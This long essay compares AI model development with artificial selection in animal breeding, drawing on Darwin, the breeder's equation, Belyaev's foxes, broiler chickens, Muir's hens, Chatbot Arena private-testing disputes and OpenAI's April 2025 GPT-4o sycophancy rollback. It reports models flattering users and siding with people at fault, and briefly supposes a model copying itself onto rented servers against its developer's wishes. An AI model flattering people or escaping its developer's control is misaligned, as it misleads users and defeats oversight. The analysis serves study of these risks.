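Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that AI companies should use about as much compute to train models as to serve users, provided they can shift compute freely between the two. Developers can often get similar performance either by training a model for longer or by letting a less trained model do more work on each request. Epoch AI starts from a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A modern model trains on roughly 10 trillion tokens, each of which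 takes about three times as much compute as a token generated for a user. Training therefore takes about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, which is close to 36 trillion, and Epoch AI argues that this is not a coincidence.

The measured share of compute that goes to inference depends on whose chips are counted. In a study of AI companies' profits, Epoch AI takes 40 per cent as the share for OpenAI. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a high estimate that this takes up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. If OpenAI has 100 units and uses 40 for inference, adding Microsoft's 25 raises the share to 65 out of 125, or 52 per cent. Companies may also rent out chips they own instead of running their own models on them. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which also develops AI, rents some of its capacity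 to Anthropic and Google.

A developer can withdraw a model that needs too much compute even when people like it. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5, which it described as large and compute-intensive, from its API in three months. It said that GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost. GPT-4.5 was among OpenAI's most capable models, but each answer used chips that could have served several customers with another model.

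### How long a model leads

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led its rivals for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

By late 2026, a new model's advantage could fade within a few months. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but its run rate then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November. GPT-6.2 followed to a mixed reception, and one early tester advised programmers to stay with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which was only a few months old. Google released Neon in late November, and Amazon released Ergo, its first open model, a few days later.

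Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed just before, from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) blames users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while noting claims that customers use less in summer. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year, so a company can lose its lead in quality and keep growing fast.

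The fitness of a single model is hard to measure because each model leads only briefly. Anthropic says it buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If each model leads for three months, the lead changes four to six times between order and delivery, and the chips end up running a model that did not exist when the company ordered them. Most of the compute bought because of a model's success therefore goes to its successors.

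### Investors

Developers have to pay for compute before it earns anything, so one that wants to grow faster than its revenue allows needs investors. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for each dollar customers paid. The extra $1.09 came mainly from money it had raised earlier. OpenAI can therefore run more instances and train more successors than its customers pay for.

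Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, about $2 billion of it for co-founders who sold shares of their own. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports. The $107.3 billion total is more than three times what Anthropic earned from customers in the first nine months of the year. The company plans to spend some of the money raised on compute.

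But investors choose companies and seldom models. The shares that Google and the others bought in the private sale carry no votes, and a special class of founders' shares holds 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general matters. Investors can help Anthropic run more copies of Claude but have little say in which version it runs. Some may have influence in other ways. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes. Google can therefore gain through its shares and chip contracts when a customer leaves Google's model for Claude.

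Investors' opinions of an AI company can change faster than its products do. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the company closed its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion. Claude is very unlikely to have become much worse in the week of the cut. Investors were valuing the company's future growth, and they had revised their estimate of it.

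That guess can help make itself true. A company that investors expect to grow raises more money, buys more chips, trains a better model and grows. The reverse can also happen. OpenAI has cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought, and its investors say they are more worried since sales stopped rising. OpenAI still had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it could keep running a model for a while after customers stopped choosing it. But it has also signed up for around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, about fifteen times its run rate, and cannot pay for that without much more revenue or investment.

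### The circularity objection

The claim that GPT-6 spread because it was fit explains nothing if the only evidence of its fitness is that it spread. Treating fitness as a disposition does not remove the problem, because someone still has to measure the disposition, and growth in users, revenue or compute measures only what happened. Compute share is the worst of these measures because managers set it. If they give model B more chips, its larger share reflects their decision and is not independent evidence of its fitness.

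To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher needs a trait that can be measured before the growth it is meant to explain, and a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, a researcher could predict that models that do the same tasks for 40 per cent less will gain a larger share of tokens within three months. This prediction specifies the trait, the measure and the period, and it would be false if cheaper models did not gain share. In biology, the claim that white hares survive better on snow is testable because researchers can record a hare's colour before they know whether it survives.

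OpenAI made a prediction of this kind when it expected spending to rise after the launch of GPT-6.2. By the end of November, its run rate was almost 20 per cent below its internal outlook for the quarter, so the prediction was tested and proved wrong. The explanation that customers found the model disappointing is weaker, because people offered it after they had seen the sales. It would be stronger if someone had recorded early testers' ratings before the launch, done the same for many other models, and found that low ratings regularly came before slow growth.

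A single launch or pair of models is weak evidence that a trait matters, because models differ in many ways. Suppose a researcher uses the trait to predict whether the new model will gain share in each of ten launches. Coin tosses would get nine or more right about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024), so nine correct predictions would be fairly strong evidence that the trait matters. The evidence is weaker if the ten models compete with one another, because one model's gain is another's loss and the predictions are not independent.

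The developer may also see the same test scores and give the highest-scoring model more chips, a lower price and the default place in its app. The scores would then predict growth even if customers could not tell the models apart. A better test would offer randomly chosen users two versions at the same price and speed and measure which one they keep using. Developers run such trials privately, so they can test claims about fitness that outsiders cannot.

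Even a trait that passes this test predicts growth on only one measure. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. If customers pay 40 per cent less per task and request 50 per cent more tasks, revenue falls by 10 per cent. They would have to request 67 per cent more to keep revenue level. A lower price could therefore make a model fitter by tokens but less fit by revenue, and whether it leaves more descendants would depend on which measure its developer cared about.

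## What breeders intend and what they get

A developer that selects models by revenue or test scores is much like a farmer who selects hens by the eggs they lay. The measure determines which variants have descendants, but those descendants may also differ in ways it does not cover. Breeders have selected this way for far longer than AI companies, and a few of their experiments show how large the changes in other traits can be.

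### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Darwin opened *The Origin of Species* (1859) with pigeons, sheep and garden flowers. According to *Artificial Selection, or Adaptation to Human Demands*, he probably thought that readers who had seen what breeders could do would more easily believe that nature could do the same. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his later book on domesticated species, he distinguished methodical, unconscious and natural selection.

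In natural selection nobody chooses which animals breed, but breeders do, either methodically or unconsciously. Sheep breeders in Saxony selected methodically. They put each merino on a table and studied it three times, some months apart, grading it each time so that only the best would breed. A man who wants good pointers selects unconsciously. He gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those without meaning to change the breed, though Darwin thought that centuries of this would alter it.

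The owner of the pointers knows which dog he prefers but has no goal for the breed. Darwin admitted that this is a matter of degree, since anyone who breeds from a good animal hopes for good offspring.

Small preferences can add up to a result nobody intended. Two English farmers, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock of Leicester sheep descended from the stock of the breeder Robert Bakewell. Neither crossed his sheep with other stock, yet after fifty years the flocks looked like different varieties. Fantail pigeons may have begun with a bird whose fourteen tail feathers were slightly spread, and Darwin wrote that whoever first favoured such a bird never dreamed what its descendants would become.

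Natural selection also acts on farm animals. Where owners were too poor to feed their animals all year, the animals had to find their own food, and Darwin thought this could split a species into local breeds without anyone choosing them.

### Analogue or special case

Historians and biologists disagree about whether artificial selection merely resembles natural selection or is an instance of it. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) traces the idea of artificial selection to breeders who wrote before Darwin. Christian Carl André, a member of a circle of sheep breeders in Moravia, proposed a German term for it in 1812. Most writers on breeding believed it could change a species only within fixed limits. Alfred Russel Wallace, who also discovered natural selection, thought evidence from domestic animals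 should not count in arguments about new species.

According to Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues, Darwin treated breeding as a proven case of a general process and inferred that the same process works in the wild. He used unconscious selection to connect the two, because people take part in it without aiming at the result. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that Darwin's comparison persuaded people that selection works but also left them with a false division between artificial and natural selection.

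Darwin's list supports the historians because it puts natural selection beside the two kinds that people carry out. But they weaken their case when they write that unconscious selection can happen without human intervention. Darwin defined it by what people keep and destroy, so without people it would be natural selection and could not link natural selection to artificial selection.

The disagreement matters for arguments that apply conclusions about wild species to bred ones. Lewontin's conditions for evolution do not depend on who selects, so an argument that rests only on them applies to both wolves and dairy cows, while one that also requires animals to survive without help applies only to wolves. Lord and colleagues point out that breeders have selected broilers, chickens raised for meat, so hard for growth that the birds reproduce poorly unless farmers manage their feed closely, yet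 farmers raise billions of them a year.

People can also cause selection that they do not want. *Artificial Selection, or Adaptation to Human Demands* describes work by Fred Allendorf and Jeffrey Hard on hunting and fishing, which they call unnatural selection. Unlike breeders, trophy hunters kill the animals they prize. If hunters keep removing the largest deer, the deer may evolve to be smaller and to mature earlier.

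### What counts as domesticated

Many definitions of domestication call an animal domestic if people control its feeding, safety and reproduction. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (2025), Spengler, Tang and colleagues sorted about fifty published definitions by nine criteria, including benefit to people, deliberate breeding, ownership and control. They accept only two of the nine, which are that the change must be heritable and that it must happen across a population. A tamed animal therefore does not count as domesticated, because it cannot pass on its tameness.

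*Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* defines domestication as a change in a population's heritable traits that results from interactions with humans. This definition covers garden weeds, city birds that have evolved to cope with noise, and the peppered moth. The paper accepts these as cases of domestication and predicts that most life on Earth will be domesticated before long.

Lord and colleagues define domestication as evolution in response to a human-made environment. They call a population domestic if it can no longer sustain itself anywhere else. They reject direct human control as a test because 76 to 83 per cent of dogs live outside it. Brookshire (2025) reported in *National Geographic* that the new definition includes bedbugs but excludes horses and pigs. Horses don't qualify because some herds sustain themselves in the wild.

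Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that a population can become domestic under this definition without evolving. House cats in Europe depend on human settlements, but cats that people took to Australia live in remote desert, so the same animals change category when people move them. Kohl would keep the older idea that a domesticated population provides something people use and evolves to provide more of it.

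Kosovsky, Glazko and Glazko (2026) argued that domestication is too consequential to treat mainly as a matter of formal definition. In *Invited reply*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) answered that science needs definitions, and spent most of their reply on Lord and colleagues, whose system they find too complicated. They also point out that conservation could make a species more domesticated under that system. For example, coyotes returned to the forests of upstate New York after protection and drove out the feral cats, so the cats there now depend more on people.

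Lord and colleagues can accept the cats and the coyotes because they say that whether a population is domesticated depends on its surroundings as well as its genes. Their critics want "domestication" to describe what has changed in the organism. Clement, in *Exploring the Semantic Bog of Definitions of Domestication*, doubts that any universal definition will work, because such definitions hide what people did and how differently societies live with other species. Some researchers have already adopted the new definition, for example in *Evolution of crop phenotypic spaces through domestication*.

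If things that are not alive can be domesticated, AI models easily meet the broad definitions of domestication. They cannot exist without machines that people build, and their traits change as a result of what people do with them. But a model that copied itself onto rented servers against its developer's wishes would also meet those definitions. Defining domestication by control of reproduction is more useful for AI because it separates that model from one whose developer decides on every copy. This definition also allows a population to go feral, which Spengler and colleagues rule out because they hold that evolution cannot run backwards.

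### The breeder's equation

Breeders can estimate how much of what they select will reach the next generation. The usual formula is

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, *S*, is the average trait value of the animals chosen as parents minus the average of the whole population. The response, *R*, is the average of the offspring minus the old population average. Heritability, *h²*, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. It lies between 0 and 1.

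Suppose a flock averages 100, the chosen parents average 110, and *h²* is 0.3. Then *S* is 10, *R* is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the next generation averages 103. Most of the parents' advantage is lost because it came from good feed, good health or luck. If *S* and *h²* stay the same, the average reaches 115 after five generations.

In practice, both numbers can change. Selection uses up genetic variation, which lowers *h²*. Keeping all the animals in identical pens raises it, because less of the variation then comes from their surroundings. Heritability describes a trait in a particular population under particular conditions, so a figure from one farm may not hold on another.

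### Why other traits move

Breeding for one trait often changes others. The same genes often affect several traits, and offspring tend to inherit together the genes that lie close to each other on a chromosome. An animal also has a limited supply of energy, and what goes into muscle cannot go into anything else. Darwin called this pattern correlation of growth. In *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication*, he reported that the length of pigeons' feet varies with the length of their beaks, so a fancier who selects only for beaks will also change the feet.

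Quantitative geneticists calculate the change in an unselected trait *Y*, when breeders select on trait *X*, as

$$CR_Y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_G\,\sigma_Y$$

Here *i* is the intensity of selection, or how many standard deviations the chosen parents lie above the average. *h_X* and *h_Y* are the square roots of the heritabilities of *X* and *Y*. *r_G* is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise *X* also raise *Y*. *σ_Y* is the standard deviation of *Y*.

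Suppose a breeder keeps the best fifth of the animals, which makes *i* roughly 1.4, and that *h_X* = 0.6, *h_Y* = 0.5, *r_G* = 0.4 and *σ_Y* = 10. Selection improves *X* by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 genetic standard deviations. Because the genetic correlation is 0.4, *Y* rises by 0.84 × 0.4 = 0.336 of its own genetic standard deviations. One genetic standard deviation of *Y* is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, so *Y* rises by 1.68 points in a generation.

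Selecting directly on *Y* with the same intensity would have raised it by 1.4 × 0.5² × 10 = 3.5 points, so the accidental change is almost half as large as a deliberate one. Over ten generations the accidental change comes to about 17 points, or 1.7 standard deviations, if none of the quantities changes. With a correlation of −0.4, *Y* would fall by the same amount, which would be harmful if *Y* is the strength of the animal's legs.

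### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness at Novosibirsk. He suspected that breeding for tameness alone would also produce other features common in domestic animals, such as white patches and floppy ears. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after his death, described it in 1999. The team started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the team graded them, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined. The team bred only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females.

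Foxes in the tamest grade, which sought people out and licked them as dogs do, made up 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by the time Trut wrote. She estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people, close to the 0.3 in the example above.

Other traits changed too. A white star on the forehead appeared in 12.4 per cent of the tame foxes and 0.71 per cent of unselected farm foxes. Tightly curled tails appeared in 9.4 and 0.83 per cent respectively. Floppy ears, which popular accounts of the experiment often mention, were only slightly more common in the tame foxes, at 0.23 per cent against 0.17.

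In a 2020 critique, Lord, Larson and two colleagues traced the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found evidence of tame and spotted foxes there decades before Belyaev began. The starting population was therefore not wild, and some of the supposedly new traits predated his experiment. The researchers also compared domestic species and found little support for the idea that a standard set of traits, the "domestication syndrome", comes with tameness.

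The critique does not dispute that the foxes became much tamer under selection, but it weakens the claim that tameness caused the other changes. Very few males fathered each generation, so if some of the tamest also happened to carry a gene for white spots, the spots would have spread along with them. A single tame line makes it hard to tell this accident from a biological link. Several separate lines that all developed white stars would be much better evidence of a link. Spengler and colleagues keep the word "syndrome" but use it only for similar changes that have evolved in many species, without assuming a shared genetic cause.

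### Broiler chickens

The evidence on broilers is better because the University of Alberta has kept two strains without selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised both on the same feed as a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days the 1957, 1978 and 2005 birds weighed on average 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. Since the feed was the same, most of the difference must be genetic. The 2005 birds also needed about half as much feed per kilogram of growth as the 1957 birds, which is what the industry wanted.

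Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) scored how well 51,000 British broilers from 176 flocks walked at an average age of 40 days. They found that 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk, even though farmers had already culled the worst cases. The main risk factors were associated with rapid growth. Farmers control some of these, such as how many hours of darkness the birds get, so breeding is only part of the cause.

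Heart growth did not keep up either. Carl Schmidt and colleagues (2009) compared a modern strain with one unselected since the 1950s. At five weeks, breast muscle made up 18 per cent of the modern birds' weight and 9 per cent of the older birds'. After the second week, the modern birds' hearts shrank relative to their bodies. A heart that has to supply so much muscle can fail, and fluid then collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites.

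Breeders unintentionally produced lame chickens by selecting for growth and feed efficiency. A bird with slightly worse legs could still have more offspring if it did well on those traits. Once these problems became obvious, breeding companies began selecting for leg and heart health too. The genetic correlation between fast growth and leg problems is below 1, so breeders can find fast-growing birds with sound legs. Selecting for two traits at once slows progress on each.

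### Hens chosen by the cage

William Muir (1996) changed what he selected instead of adding a trait. Hens that share a cage may peck one another to death, and breeding from the best individual layers can make this worse. Suppose a hen lays 20 extra eggs a year by driving four cage-mates away from the feed, and each of them lays 10 fewer. Her own record is the best in the cage, but the cage as a whole lays 20 fewer eggs.

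Muir caged hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on how its cage performed. The annual death rate fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third. In a comparison line of unselected hens, housed one to a cage where no other hen could hurt them, 9.1 per cent died.

In Muir's counts, eggs per hen rose from 91 a year to 237. Most of the gain came from survival, since the average hen lived for 348 days of the year instead of 169. Hens also laid more often, on 68 per cent of the days they were alive instead of 52 per cent.

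Some of the fall in deaths may reflect differences between years, because it happened mostly within one generation. Muir also did not select a line bird by bird in the same crowded cages, so the experiment does not measure how much worse that would have been. The birds in each cage were relatives, which helped because a hen that spared her sisters spared copies of her own genes. Selection by cage would probably have worked more slowly with unrelated birds.

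### How AI development compares with breeding

Darwin thought that breeders could hardly select for anything except external traits, and rarely cared about the rest. AI developers see test scores, users' ratings and samples of conversation, but nobody can yet tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. A trait can therefore spread because it happens to go with a good score. Sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them, may be a by-product of selecting for high ratings, as bad legs were a by-product of selecting for growth. Unlike breeders, developers can test a model in thousands of invented situations before release. Muir's hens suggest a further risk with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. If a company tests each agent alone and then runs many together, it may pick ones that do well at the others' expense.

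AI models pass on their traits much more faithfully than cattle do, even after fine-tuning. But the selector can still get less than it selected for. Suppose a company tests twenty versions that average 100 and keeps the one that scored 110. If only 60 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences, and the rest is luck with the questions, the winner will on average score about 106 on a fresh test. This is the breeder's equation with 0.6 in place of *h²*, although the model has not changed.

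Faithful copying also preserves faults. Mating reshuffles animals' genes, so a breeder can sometimes separate good meat from bad legs over several generations. A model's weights are copied as a block, so a developer who wants to remove a fault usually has to train against it, and that training can change other traits.

Buckley and Burgess turned one stock of sheep into two varieties because each followed his own taste. The largest models have far fewer developers than sheep have breeders, and if those developers judge their models by the same public tests, the models may differ less than the two flocks did. Broiler breeding has also become concentrated, with a few companies supplying most of the world's stock. Selection also depends on how many candidates each company has to choose from. Darwin quoted a remark that the sheep of poor people in parts of Yorkshire could never improve because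 they were kept in small lots, which left too few animals to choose from. Training costs keep the number of very large models small, but a developer can make many cheap variants of each one by fine-tuning.

A chicken generation takes about a year under commercial breeding, so the broilers of 2005 were at most about fifty generations removed from those of 1957. Fine-tuning can produce a new model in hours, and a company may replace its main model within months. Leg failure in a broiler appears within six weeks, while the breeder is still watching. A fault in a model may come to light only after months of use, when the company has already trained the successor, perhaps partly on the old model's answers. A company that keeps its old weights can still compare the two models directly. Lord and colleagues note that biologists can almost never compare a domestic species with its wild ancestor this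 way, except in laboratory studies that store the early generations, such as one on yeast that ran for about 10,000 generations.

The largest difference is where the variants come from. Darwin wrote that man does not try to cause variability and can act only on variations that nature gives him first, so nobody would try to breed a fantail before seeing a pigeon with an odd tail. Biotechnologists already cause variation themselves in directed evolution, which *Artificial Selection, or Adaptation to Human Demands* describes from a review by Jesse Bloom and Frances Arnold. They repeatedly mutate a protein and keep the versions that work better. AI developers go further by choosing which variation to produce. If they want a model that is better at chemistry, they can write chemistry problems and train on them instead of waiting for such a model to appear. A trait can therefore become common because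 developers keep putting it in, as may have happened with English-only models on Hugging Face.

Developers design the training, though, and the training algorithm finds the weights. The same weights affect a model's chemistry, manners and honesty, so improving one can change the others, as happened in the chickens. A chicken breeder can measure the genetic correlation, *r_G*, from the records of thousands of related birds. An AI developer usually has a few large models to compare and has to test for traits to find out which ones changed.

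## How developers and users select among models

AI companies test candidate versions of a new model to learn their traits, then release one. This is what Darwin called methodical selection, because the staff have a result in mind. Users' choices are closer to what he called unconscious selection. A person who keeps using a chatbot with a pleasant manner is not trying to shape the next version, but developers record such choices and use them to pick and train versions.

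### Comparing versions before release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI chooses versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI published it after one of its choices went wrong. The company tries out many small changes to training separately, combines the promising ones into a single model and then tests that model. It made five major updates to GPT-4o this way within a year of launching it in ChatGPT.

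Staff run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced employees also do a "vibe check" by talking to the model at length. Safety tests mostly check whether the model might help a malicious user, and a bad result can stop a release. Once the model seems better, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The company then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people use each version.

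None of these tests measures exactly what the staff want, which is a model that is useful to its users. OpenAI calls its offline evaluations a proxy for that. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, models that score well on a mathematics test are usually good at mathematics, but a company that picks versions by their scores also favours those that do well for other reasons, such as having seen similar questions in training.

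Suppose a developer tests several versions of a model, and their scores vary for three unrelated reasons. General usefulness accounts for half of the variance, skill at the kind of question tested for 30 per cent, and luck for 20 per cent. If the developer picks a version that scored 15 points above average, then on average 7.5 of those points come from usefulness, 4.5 from skill at that kind of question, and 3 from luck. The version will still be 12 points ahead, on average, on a new test of the same kind, so the developer may think the result is sound. Users, who ask other kinds of question, get an advantage of only 7.5 points.

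### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The same three ingredients are at the centre of a dispute over Chatbot Arena, the site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that people also use to rank sports teams. If models A and B have scores *s_A* and *s_B*, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

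A model that leads another by 10 points should win 51.4 per cent of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win 64 per cent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many unreleased versions on the site under invented names and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for models that read images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private versions from universities.

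Publishing only the best of several scores inflates a model's ranking even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is based on a limited number of votes and the highest tends to be a lucky one. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

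The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. With the margins reported for the larger model, a gap of 38 points between its two versions would come up by luck only about 3 per cent of the time. Voters therefore probably did prefer one version, so a developer that tests both and publishes the better one gains from a real difference as well as from luck.

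How much a developer gains from testing many versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported its result in two ways, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and of about 50 points from twenty. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.87. The first gain implies a standard deviation of 65 points between versions and the second implies 27, so they cannot describe the same set of versions.

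Arena, as the organisation behind the site is now called, similarly objected in its reply that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. By its own estimate, a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes arrive. That is plausible as an estimate of luck alone, since a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6 per cent of contests.

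Arena also said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It said it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this answer disappointing because he thought it skipped over the paper's point. Developers see the private scores before they decide which version to release, so the published score still reflects a choice among many versions. Arena did promise that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

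Fresh votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from being better at pleasing Arena's visitors. The organisers see nothing wrong with the second part. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This would be right if people voting on a single anonymous answer wanted the same things as customers who use a model for months. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation ranked second on the site. Meta released a slightly different version to the public, and users could not understand why the model had ranked so high.

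Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on questions and votes from the site. When they raised the share of this data in the fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI model as the judge, so the result can't establish how the model would do in votes on the site. The objection is fair, but the experiment still supports the narrower claim that a model can improve a great deal on one kind of question and hardly at all elsewhere.

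Private testing gives developers more of this data. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, the share of the site's questions they could collect rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 per cent. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its product.

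### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew from early feedback that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

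*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published on 29 April, says the company meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, but paid too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, published on 2 May, describes what had changed in training.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to sample requests, and several reward signals score each answer. The signals measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI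 concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 10 per cent of the reward, the honest answer gets 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63, so training favours honesty. If they make up 40 per cent, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. Training starts to favour flattery once users' ratings make up more than a third of the reward. Several small adjustments can together pass that point even if none would do so alone.

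The company's tests did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but the release process did not test for it and did not yet include the company's research on emotional reliance.

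OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because a few experienced people had vague concerns about it. It released the model based on positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try versions early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities, which would still allow them to choose a flattering one.

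This account comes from OpenAI, which did not publish the results of the A/B test or the weight it had given to users' ratings. It said only that those ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much from the other changes. Still, the process resembled breeding. Users judged one answer at a time, as the owner of the pointers judged one dog at a time, and the model acquired a trait that neither they nor OpenAI had planned.

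### Choosing a version and changing one

The company used users' opinions twice in the April update. Thumbs-up ratings were part of training, which alters one model's weights, and the A/B test was part of selection, in which the company compares finished versions and keeps one without altering any. Because both relied on whether users liked the answers, the A/B test was unlikely to reveal that users liked them for a bad reason. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged by a different standard.

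A company that only selects among candidates cannot get a model better than the best of them or worse than the worst. If all 27 versions flatter people to about the same degree, choosing among them will not produce an honest one. Picking one of 27 versions also conveys less information than five yes-or-no answers, which are enough to single out one version in 32. Training, by contrast, can use millions of ratings and can push a model beyond anything in the original set of candidates.

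Unlike a dog, which doesn't pass its training on to its puppies, a fine-tuned model passes on what it learned to the models built from it. Training on users' ratings can therefore affect later models even if the company never compares two versions.

Selection and training also repair faults differently. OpenAI used selection to remove GPT-4o's flattery when it restored the earlier version, which it could do in a day because it had kept the old weights. Changing the system prompt was neither selection nor training, since it changed only the model's instructions. If the company had found the flattery a year later, after building successors on the same weights, it would have had to train against it.

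Counting the users of "GPT-4o" would not reveal any of this, because the flattering version and its replacement had the same name. Measuring the fitness of either version would require counting its users separately, and the flattering one was in general use for only a few days.

### How people rate flattery

An experiment can show whether people prefer flattery when nothing else about the model changes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these writers to be at fault. In 51 per cent of cases, on average, the models said the writer was not at fault.

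In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable. Participants then answered questions, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

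| Difference between the flattering and the critical model | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
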